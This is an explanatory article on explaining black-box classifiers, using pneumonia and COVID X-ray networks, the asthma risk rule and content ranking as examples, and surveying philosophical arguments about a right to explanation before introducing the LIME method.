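# Explaining black-box classifiers: from medical diagnosis to content ranking

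## What is a black-box classifier, and what counts as explaining it?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to a category. A spam filter is a classifier, and so is the program a bank uses to sort loan applicants into those likely and unlikely to repay. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. Programmers write a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers on examples until the formula's outputs come close to the known answers. A classifier is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because its owner keeps the model secret or because the model is too complex.

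Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of such models understandable. The idea is decades old, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise as a formal field to 2016. That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a funding programme for it, and the European Union adopted a data-protection law that some people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

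Medicine is the standard case in this debate. For example, a classifier may score chest X-rays for pneumonia, and a doctor may treat a patient or send her home partly because of the score. A technically similar classifier can score posts on a social platform for hate speech. The platform may delete a high-scoring post, or its ranking system (the software that orders posts for each user) may demote it, which means placing it lower without removing it.

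### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose five patients have X-rays, and someone later establishes which of them had pneumonia.

| X-ray | Score | Pneumonia? | Outcome at threshold 0.5 | Outcome at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | yes | correct alarm | correct alarm |
| B | 0.72 | no | false positive | false positive |
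| C | 0.44 | yes | false negative | correct alarm |
| D | 0.30 | no | correct all-clear | false positive |
| E | 0.08 | no | correct all-clear | correct all-clear |

A false positive is a healthy patient who is flagged, and a false negative is a sick patient who is not. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 correctly flags patient C but also wrongly flags patient D. The scores are the same in both columns. So a full answer to "why did the system flag patient C?" must cover both the computation that produced 0.44 and the people who decided that 0.44 was enough.

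Real systems make the same trade-off on a larger scale. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set an X-ray classifier's threshold to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, a level that might suit a screening programme. At the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), about 1.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia. Their figures imply that among 10,000 such X-rays the classifier would catch 114 of 120 cases but also flag some 7,440 X-rays without pneumonia. An explanation of any single alarm would have to mention that the classifier flags about three in four X-rays.

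A platform faces the same choice when it sets a threshold for hate speech, because a lower threshold catches more hateful posts and more harmless ones. It can also set two thresholds, such as 0.95 for deletion and 0.7 for demotion.

### What a deep network computes

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the X-ray classifier that Zech and colleagues rebuilt. The model is old by current standards, but researchers have examined it more thoroughly than most. On 420 test images, it scored somewhat better than the average of four radiologists on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, though neither the model nor the radiologists had the patients' histories, which doctors normally use.

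CheXNet is a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The input is an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel a number for brightness. The first layer multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sums (setting every negative sum to zero, for instance). The results are the input to the second layer, and so on through 121 layers. Just before the end, the image has become a list of 1,024 numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₂₄. The last layer forms one weighted sum of them,

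*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*a*₁₀₂₄ + *b*,

and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A sum of 1.73 becomes a score of 0.85.

A training procedure sets the weights automatically. For each training image with a pneumonia label, it assigns a penalty proportional to −log(score), which is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1. For images without the label, the penalty is proportional to −log(1 − score). The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this over roughly 100,000 images.

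Rajpurkar and colleagues call the network's output a probability of pneumonia, but it isn't the patient's chance of having the disease. Because pneumonia labels were rare, they weighted the training penalties so that the few positive images counted as much in total as the many negative ones. If 1.2 per cent of the images are positive, the training formula implies that an ideal network would give a score of 0.5 to an X-ray with a 1.2 per cent chance of pneumonia, and 0.85 to one with a chance of about 6 per cent. The scores still rank patients sensibly.

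Reading the weights would not show someone why an X-ray scored 0.85, even though the weights and the pixels together fix the output exactly. Zech and colleagues counted 6,963,081 parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers) in their version. Reading one per second would take about eighty days, and no single weight stands for "cloudy patch in the left lower lung". What a weight contributes depends on the image and on millions of other weights, so the complete record of the arithmetic is accurate but would barely help a reader understand the score.

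### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason a classifier can be a black box is secrecy. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box to defendants because its owner does not publish the formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts such proprietary models as black boxes, along with models too complicated for anyone to understand. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but the formula might still be hard to read.

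A classifier can be opaque to a reader because she lacks expertise. If she cannot read code, publishing the code will not help her by itself, but she can learn to read it or have someone competent explain it to her.

Scale is the hardest source of opacity to remove. Rajpurkar and colleagues published CheXNet's design, and the X-ray collection behind it is also public, so secrecy is hardly a factor. Zech and colleagues had the expertise they needed and every weight of their own version. Yet they learned only by looking through images by hand that two departments of one hospital used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's X-rays were archived with inverted colours and distinctive text, and a network could tell the two departments apart without a single error.

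One model can be opaque in all three ways at once, and to different people for different reasons. Afroogh and colleagues define a black box in terms of who can't understand it. A model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the subject, or to ordinary users, and making it transparent to one group need not make it transparent to the others. A platform's classifier for labeling posts is typically secret from its users, unreadable for most of them even if it were published, and too large for the platform's own engineers to follow.

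### What "explanation" can mean

People who ask for an explanation of a classifier may want different things, and much confusion comes from answering one request as if it were another.

An explanation can cover a single output or the whole model. "This X-ray scored 0.85, and would have scored 0.4 without the cloudy patch on the left" explains one output, while "Scores run higher for X-rays from portable scanners" describes the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that most methods then available would at best give accounts that are "locally reliable but globally misleading".

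Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, the NIH and Mount Sinai in New York. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone would therefore put a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one about 86 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), so a network could gain a lot from recognising the hospital. An explanation of one X-ray might accurately point to a cloudy patch in the lung and still give a doctor no hint that the network also uses the hospital to make predictions.

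Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its computation. Rudin's example, for the same task as COMPAS, predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. These rules fully explain how the model reached its output. CheXNet needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced in a separate step after training. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a heat map over the X-ray, marking the areas that counted most towards the score. Both kinds of explanation describe how the model works rather than how the world works, so even a perfect explanation of the score would leave open why the patient is coughing.

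The last distinction, between causes and justification, matters most for what follows. According to Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, one common way to explain an event is to name a difference maker, a factor without which the event would not have happened. For example, the window broke because someone threw a rock. A justification instead gives reasons that show a decision to be right.

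An experiment on X-rays shows the difference between the two. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks of CheXNet's design to detect COVID-19. As was common at the time, they took the positive images from one source (largely figures in scientific publications) and the negative images from another (the NIH). X-rays usually carry a small marker labeling the left or right side of the body, and the style of marker differed between the two sources. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive image and a negative image. An image that received the marker typical of positive cases got a higher predicted chance of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

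So for such an image, "the score is high partly because of the marker" is a true and well-tested causal explanation, since the researchers changed the marker and observed the effect on the score. But it does not justify the score, because the style of a letter in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on whether the patient is infected.

The marker could count as evidence because it was associated with the disease in those data, and the same may also have been true of hospital of origin in the pneumonia study. But such an association is reliable only while the data come from the same sources. The network trained on two hospital systems ranked a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from those systems, but 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from a third. Even where the association holds, it is not a finding in the patient's lungs that a doctor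 can use.

The reverse can also happen. A radiologist may look at an X-ray that scored high because of its marker, find a real infection, and give good reasons for the diagnosis. Those reasons justify treatment but don't explain the score. On the platform, a post that quotes an insult to condemn it might score high for hate speech because of the quoted word. That word explains the score even though the label is wrong.

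It is also unclear whose reasons a justification would contain. Taylor doubts that an automated system has reasons, and compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The engineers and the company do have reasons, such as those for choosing what the training procedure rewards, but they may not disclose them.

### Who asks, and what for

People differ in which of these explanations they want. *Explaining Explanations in AI* draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that answers to why-questions should be contrastive and selective. A doctor who asks "why pneumonia?" often means "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?", and she wants the two or three causes that bear on that choice, out of the millions of numbers that went into the score.

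The level of detail needed also depends on who is asking. Taylor imagines a viewer who asks why YouTube recommended a conspiracy video. The answer "It resembles videos you have watched" may be true and enough for the viewer. Someone studying the platform's effect on society would want to know whether YouTube recommends similar videos in this case because people who watch conspiracy videos tend to keep watching for hours.

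| Who asks | A typical question | What the person would do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which features of the input produce the errors? | Repair the training data or the model |
| Doctor | What in this X-ray raised the score? | Follow the score or overrule it for this patient |
| Patient | Why this diagnosis, and how sure is it? | Consent to treatment, seek a second opinion or complain |
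| Regulator | What does the model depend on across all patients, and for whom does it fail? | Approve, restrict or withdraw the product |
| Viewer of a feed | Why am I seeing this post? | Change settings, or discount what the feed shows |
| Author of a post | What in my post led to the demotion? | Edit the post or appeal |
| Outside researcher | Which kinds of posts does the system raise or lower overall? | Measure the effects on public debate and publish them |

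The patient and the author are decision subjects, people whom a decision is about or affects. A viewer can be one too, since the ranking determines what she sees. The others mostly ask for explanations on someone else's behalf or for their own work.

The same fact can be very useful to one of these people and of little use to another. With the result about the markers, a developer can mask the corners of every image and retrain the classifier, and a doctor has reason to disregard the score, but the patient still does not know whether she is ill.

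## Why should a severe decision come with reasons?

Explicability has unusually wide official support as a principle for AI. It is the idea that people should be able to get a clear explanation of how an AI system reached a decision. Robbins (2019), in *A misdirected principle with a catch*, lists Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and a draft of the European Commission's ethics guidelines among its supporters. The principle is most compelling where a wrong decision could kill or ruin someone, and the argument for that case runs roughly as follows:

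1. Errors in such decisions are grave.
2. A model can do well on tests and still have a fault that leads to grave errors.
3. People who inspect the model's reasons will find some of these faults.
4. The people responsible for a decision must be able to overrule the model, and for that they need its reasons.
5. The person affected must be able to consent, object or adapt, and for that she needs reasons too.
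6. So the reasons behind severe decisions should be open to inspection.

Hidden faults, oversight by doctors and the claims of patients are separate grounds for giving reasons for a severe decision, so refuting one does not refute the others. They also support different kinds of explanation, since finding faults requires explaining the whole model, while a patient mostly needs an explanation of her own case.

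### Grave errors

Everyone in this debate agrees that the errors are grave. About 11 per cent of the 14,199 pneumonia patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) died. But the graver the errors, the more it matters to reduce them, which is a reason to choose the most accurate model even if nobody can understand it.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes a 2019 warning by the ethicist Alex John London that preferring explainable models over accurate ones can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed" or who undergo unnecessary tests. Suppose an opaque classifier catches 95 of 100 infections, and a classifier whose reasons doctors can follow catches 90. A hospital that chooses the explainable one misses five more infections, and that choice looks worse when the disease is more dangerous.

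Hospitals may not often have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between the two, and Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones. Still, London's point means that a decision's severity alone can't justify requiring an explanation. Explanations must either prevent errors or give people something else they are owed.

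### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Each model predicted a patient's chance of dying, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk patients treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 86 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for logistic regression, a much simpler model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

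The project also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. According to Caruana and colleagues, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides of a later talk that asthma patients also tend to seek care sooner.

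Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose that 100 asthma patients come to the hospital with pneumonia, that all of them go to intensive care, and that 5 die. Suppose also that 25 would have died at home. A model trained on these records will predict a 5 per cent risk for such patients, and the records will bear it out. If the hospital then sends the next 100 home because their risk looks low, about 20 more people will die. The model estimates

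P(death | features, the care such patients usually receive),

while the hospital needs to know

P(death | features, treatment at home).

An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. They had also received intensive care, so a model scored better on the test if it rated their risk as low.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing a single weight from negative to positive. They knew several ways to repair the networks too, such as retraining them without the asthma feature, but they were more worried about similar faults they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to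 send home.

The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the old datasets. The model adds up separate scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and people can see each score on a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too. In a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the 1990s network had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

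The case is weaker evidence for inspecting black boxes than people sometimes think, because the researchers found the asthma pattern in a readable model, not in a neural network. They inferred, plausibly, that networks trained on the same data must have learned it too. Recognizing that the rule was wrong also took medical knowledge. The researchers had only a suspicion about chest pain, and they wanted further investigation before changing the model.

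The case shows that a hospital sometimes cannot ethically run the test that would reveal a model's fault. To measure how asthma patients fare at home, it would have to send some of them home, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Someone then has to find the fault by looking at what the model has learned.

### The hospital behind the X-ray

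The network that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai ranked 93 per cent of pairs correctly on new images from those systems, but it had a different kind of hidden fault. The researchers also trained a network on each system alone, and tested all three networks on images from each system separately and from a third system, in Indiana. The table shows the percentage of pairs each network ranked correctly.

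| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

The network trained on both systems scored no higher than about 81 per cent when tested on images from either system alone. It reached 93 per cent only when the test set mixed images from both.

This is because pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73 per cent chance that the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right. If it did only as well as the table shows within each hospital system, it would correctly rank about 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733, or 93 per cent, of all pairs. So a network could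 reach the headline figure with only the modest skill at finding pneumonia shown in the table.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that the network relied on the hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues ran further experiments. They trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from an image, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. They also assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, varying only how the cases were split between the two. When both systems had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one system's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

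The network trained on both systems still scored highest of the three in Indiana, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. Mixing the data made the test score misleading, but it did not obviously make the network worse. A hospital that bought the network because of its 93 per cent score would have expected too much of it.

The pneumonia case supports the argument for reasons by confirming that a test score can hide a fault. But Zech and colleagues exposed the fault with better tests and specially built training sets, and did not need to explain any of the network's outputs. A critic of explainability can fairly reply that hospitals should demand tests on outside data.

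Outside tests can reveal a problem without identifying it. The COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and training on images from a single region did not prevent the drop. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to remove the known causes. The researchers eliminated the large age differences between patient groups and cropped the images to the lungs, but their networks still learned to recognise the source of the data. The researchers could only offer hypotheses about how, such as the patient's posture or the signature of a particular X-ray machine. An accurate explanation would have been useful here, because developers can't easily remove what a network has picked up if they don't know what it is.

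### Is reliability enough?

Several philosophers hold that a well-tested model needs no explanation. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. For example, she may trust the chemotherapy dose that such a system recommends without knowing how the system arrived at it.

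Reliability here depends on test scores, on how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and on what experts know about the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. Such a system might pass an accuracy test and still be unreliable, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

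This richer notion handles the face example easily, since anyone can see that the input is a face. The asthma fault is harder because asthma is relevant information about a pneumonia patient, and the mistake lay in how the models used it. An expert can object to that use only after someone has discovered it. Developers might change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rises, but that would already be a simple form of explanation.

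London's argument draws on the history of medicine. Doctors have long used treatments without understanding why they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. London asks why medicine should hold AI systems to a higher standard if it accepts such treatments because they demonstrably help.

The comparison is useful but limited. Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while the test of the pneumonia models measured how well they predicted deaths among patients whom doctors had already treated in the usual way. An equivalent trial would have some doctors use the system and others work without it, and researchers would count how many patients in each group recover. London's argument is strong where such a trial exists, but a good score on old records is much weaker evidence.

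Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) considers three purposes that explanations might serve. Her view on whether decision-makers need explanations to be justified is close to Durán and Jongsma's. She also argues that people can detect and correct discriminatory bias by looking at how a model's outcomes are distributed across groups, without knowing how it works inside. Finally, she thinks that knowing which features the model took into account is enough to help people reconcile their own judgement with the model's.

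Her point about groups also matters outside discrimination. A table of average predicted risk for patients with and without each condition might well have exposed the asthma problem. (A table of error rates would not have, because the predictions for asthma patients matched the records.) But someone has to choose which groups to compare. The pneumonia data had 46 features, few enough to check one by one, but a fault might depend on a pair of features, and there are 1,035 pairs. An X-ray doesn't come with a list of features to tabulate.

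### The doctor and the system decide together

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, accuracy isn't enough. In hospitals, the model's output usually goes to a doctor, who makes the final decision. Patients' outcomes therefore depend on how well the doctor and the model work together.

Suppose that a model is right with probability *p*, that the doctor accepts a share *a* of its correct outputs, and that she corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the final decision is then right with probability

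*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

A doctor using a model that is right 90 per cent of the time might accept 80 per cent of its correct outputs and correct 30 per cent of its mistakes. Together they would be right 72 + 3 = 75 per cent of the time. If the doctor alone would have been right 80 per cent of the time, using the model has made her less accurate. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise the pair's accuracy to only 77.5 per cent if the doctor treated its outputs the same way.

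In principle, good reasons would raise both *a* and *c*. A doctor can accept an output more readily if she sees that it rests on a cloudy patch in the lung, and dismiss it if she sees that it rests on a marker in the corner of the image. Buijsman concedes that the common kinds of software-generated explanations have shown little benefit so far. His case for better ones rests partly on the conjecture that people probably wouldn't take the trouble to explain important decisions to each other if it didn't help.

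Buijsman also argues that reasons help people correct mistakes. A patient may agree with a hospital on every fact in her record and still think it drew the wrong conclusion, and she can't argue against reasoning that nobody can show her. Developers could make more targeted repairs if they knew why a model failed. They can sometimes guess the cause from the pattern of errors. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Buijsman admits that the hope of targeted repairs is partly wishful thinking, since developers often have few options besides retraining a network on different data.

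His most important concession is that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system if doctors using it demonstrably do better than the available alternatives, despite all these difficulties. He doubts that this will be easy to achieve where people must either follow the system's output or actively disagree with it.

He therefore proposes to require reasons for the final decision, and to give opaque models jobs in which the decision does not rest on their output. He describes three arrangements:

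- **Sepsis.** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty about a patient. Doctors run the tests and decide from the results, which they can explain without mentioning the system.
- **Breast screening.** One radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently. If either flags a possible cancer, the woman goes for further tests. A Swedish trial of this arrangement replaced one of the usual two radiologists and found more cancers.
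- **Insurance claims.** A system pays out claims with high scores automatically. Employees examine the rest without seeing any AI advice, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from a person.

The sepsis arrangement fits the proposal best, although it assumes that doctors remain able to judge which tests a patient needs. The screening arrangement fits less well because, when only the AI system has flagged a mammogram, the radiologist saw nothing suspicious and nobody can tell the woman why she has to come back. Buijsman himself says the decision to flag is high-stakes, because false alarms can have serious consequences. A doctor can explain the eventual diagnosis, but that may be little comfort to someone who has spent two weeks fearing cancer.

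The insurance arrangement works because the company automates only the decisions that claimants welcome. In diagnosis, neither result is as safe to automate. Patients hope for an all-clear, but a mistaken one may be the most dangerous error the system can make.

### Are doctors any less opaque?

A doctor who gives reasons for a diagnosis may be wrong about what led her to it. Several philosophers conclude that demanding more of machines is a double standard. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and attributes versions of it to Cameron Buckner and to Zerilli and colleagues.

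Its defenders cite experiments on choice blindness. Researchers showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had not picked, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. If people can invent reasons this easily, a doctor's account of her own thinking might be no more faithful than software's account of a neural network.

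Peters replies that giving a reason also changes what a person does next. Someone who says she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience takes on a commitment. If she then hires someone with even less experience, people will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make the stated reason her real one from then on. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended the swapped photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about their earlier answers to a political question. The resulting change in opinion was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new opinion.

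Post-hoc explanation software normally doesn't change the model it describes. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate program that gives age as the reason because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. If a judge falsely gave age as her reason, she could start to decide by age, and people would hold her to it.

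Peters adds that expert intuition often has respectable origins. A radiologist may no longer be able to say why an image looks wrong, but she learned to read images from teachers who gave reasons, and others corrected her mistakes. A network's behavior, by contrast, comes from correlations in its training data. He acknowledges that people also absorb prejudices from their training.

He claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent, and his evidence supports no more than that. The experiments concern faces and political opinions, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. His argument is also about future decisions. A doctor's stated reason may bind her with the next patient even if it misdescribes how she diagnosed this one.

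### Consent

A patient has an interest in reasons whether or not they improve anyone's accuracy. Doctors normally need her informed consent before they treat her, which means she must understand the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and then agree. According to Buijsman, Chan argued in 2023 that doctors can't fully respect a patient's dignity and autonomy unless they can explain the diagnosis or the treatment they recommend.

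A patient whose X-ray scored 0.85 for pneumonia would want to know how likely she is to have the disease. As the previous section showed, that probability may be far less than 85 per cent. She would also want to know what else could be wrong, what antibiotics might do for her, and what could happen if she waits. It might matter to her that the score was based only on the image, without her medical history. A doctor can tell her all of this without knowing how the network computed the score. Patients similarly agreed to take aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

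A patient's consent requires an explanation of the decision and an honest account of the system's limits, but it's less clear whether it requires an explanation of the computation. The exception is when the doctor has no grounds for her recommendation except the score. She can then tell the patient how often the system is right, but not why it reached this result. London would say that a good enough record is sufficient, but Chan would disagree.

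### Informed self-advocacy

Outside medicine, people need explanations for more than consent. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) raises a moral concern about using opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions. Buijsman summarises the concern as saying that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. The most developed argument of this kind is in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022).

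One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

Vredenburgh says that these teachers lacked informed self-advocacy, by which she means the ability to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have power over them, such as courts and welfare offices. She argues that such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate if the people subject to them lack these abilities.

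To turn this interest into a right, Vredenburgh has to show that it is weighty and under threat, that explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and that they do not impose too great a burden. One alternative is to give people evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint without any explanation from the employers. But she argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to make of the evidence and would have needed to hear why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

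The explanations she has in mind are fairly abstract. Decision-makers owe people the relevant rules, the reasons for those rules, and information about what people can generally do to meet them. Experts should help people use this information free of charge, as caseworkers do in a welfare office. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earn their yearly income evenly throughout the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight of unemployment. Once people knew about this method, they could contest a mistaken debt without an individual account of how the system had reached it.

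The right to an explanation does not apply when stakes are low, and the required explanation becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. When a decision imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits such as jobs, because it may be enough that all applicants understand the criteria equally well.

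Her examples come mainly from employment, credit, welfare and the courts, and a diagnosis fits her account only partly. Patients with pneumonia can't change their behaviour to get a different diagnosis. But they can point out errors in their records, or ask why a hospital uses a certain score as its threshold for admission. To do either, they need the rule and its rationale, which the hospital can give them even if nobody can follow how the network works.

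### Is there a general right to an explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider explanations of individual bureaucratic decisions, explanations that citizens might owe one another as a matter of public reason, and general explanations of a whole automated system. For each kind, they argue that the right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or inferior to some other way of getting what matters. For instance, a welfare office might correct a wrong decision more quickly by having an official decide the case again than by working out what the software did.

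Karlan and Kugelberg also object to singling out automated decisions. Governments base many policies on scientific work that few citizens could follow, and they see no good reason to demand more justification for algorithms than for comparable policies. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to an explanation.

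Their disagreement with Vredenburgh therefore depends partly on how often people could protect themselves without being given reasons. Behm's case favours her if most applicants, unlike Behm, have no lawyer in the family, but it favours the critics if regular audits of employers would catch the same discrimination without burdening any applicant. The asthma case gives little help to either side, because researchers developing the models found the rule. They needed to be able to read a model, but no patient had to claim a right to reasons.

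Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) make a more specific objection to basing the right on self-advocacy. To help someone defend her interests, an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended decision environments", where people have to discover the criteria for a good decision as they go. The conflict arises for human decision-makers and, in a similar form, for AI systems.

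If a benefit goes to everyone below a certain income, an official can state the rule and an applicant can check it. But a committee hiring a researcher can't list in advance everything that might make a candidate outstanding. If it used only criteria that anyone can verify, such as the number of publications, it would sometimes pass over the best candidate. If it had to explain its choice fully, it would either leave out some of its reasons or have to choose by cruder standards.

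Diagnosis seems to fall between these cases. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had pneumonia, so the standard of success is fairly settled. But nobody can list every visual sign of pneumonia in advance, and a network may be accurate because it detects signs that doctors have no words for. If so, requiring it to use only signs that a patient or her lawyer could verify might cause it to misdiagnose some patients.

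Cordasco and Véliz accept that decision-makers sometimes owe people a full explanation for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. These reasons could apply to one part of a medical decision but not another. If a hospital used a neural network's pneumonia scores to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, fairness would require it to tell patients how it ranks them and why, even if no one could explain how the network scored their X-rays.

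## How do post-hoc methods explain a deep network?

Researchers apply post-hoc methods after training a network. Different methods explain different aspects of the network's score, so two correct explanations of the score for one X-ray can look quite different.

To see how these methods differ, suppose that only two things in an X-ray affect a network's estimate of pneumonia risk: a lung opacity (a cloudy patch) and a marker that portable scanners leave on the image. Someone edits the X-ray to remove either or both, then runs the network on every version.

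| Lung opacity | Portable-scanner marker | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.40 |
| no | yes | 0.30 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 |

The patient's own X-ray has both the opacity and the marker. The opacity alone adds 0.30 and the marker alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.80, so it isn't obvious how much of the 0.90 is due to each.

### LIME: a simple model of one case

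A curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to explain single outputs of any classifier. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple formula to the classifier's behaviour around one input. It answers the question "which parts of this input push the score up or down, judging by slightly altered copies of it?" The procedure has five steps:

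1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. In images, grey out the missing patches.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
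5. Find the weighted sum of at most *K* parts that comes closest to the recorded scores, counting errors on heavily weighted copies most.

In the X-ray example there are only four versions. If the original has a weight of 1, the versions with one part missing have ½ and the version with neither has ¼, the best-fitting formula is

risk ≈ −0.03 + 0.50 × opacity + 0.40 × marker.

The formula gives 0.87 for the original X-ray, close to the network's 0.90. It fits worst on the version with neither part, which has the least weight. For that version it gives −0.03, which is impossible for a risk, while the network gave 0.10.

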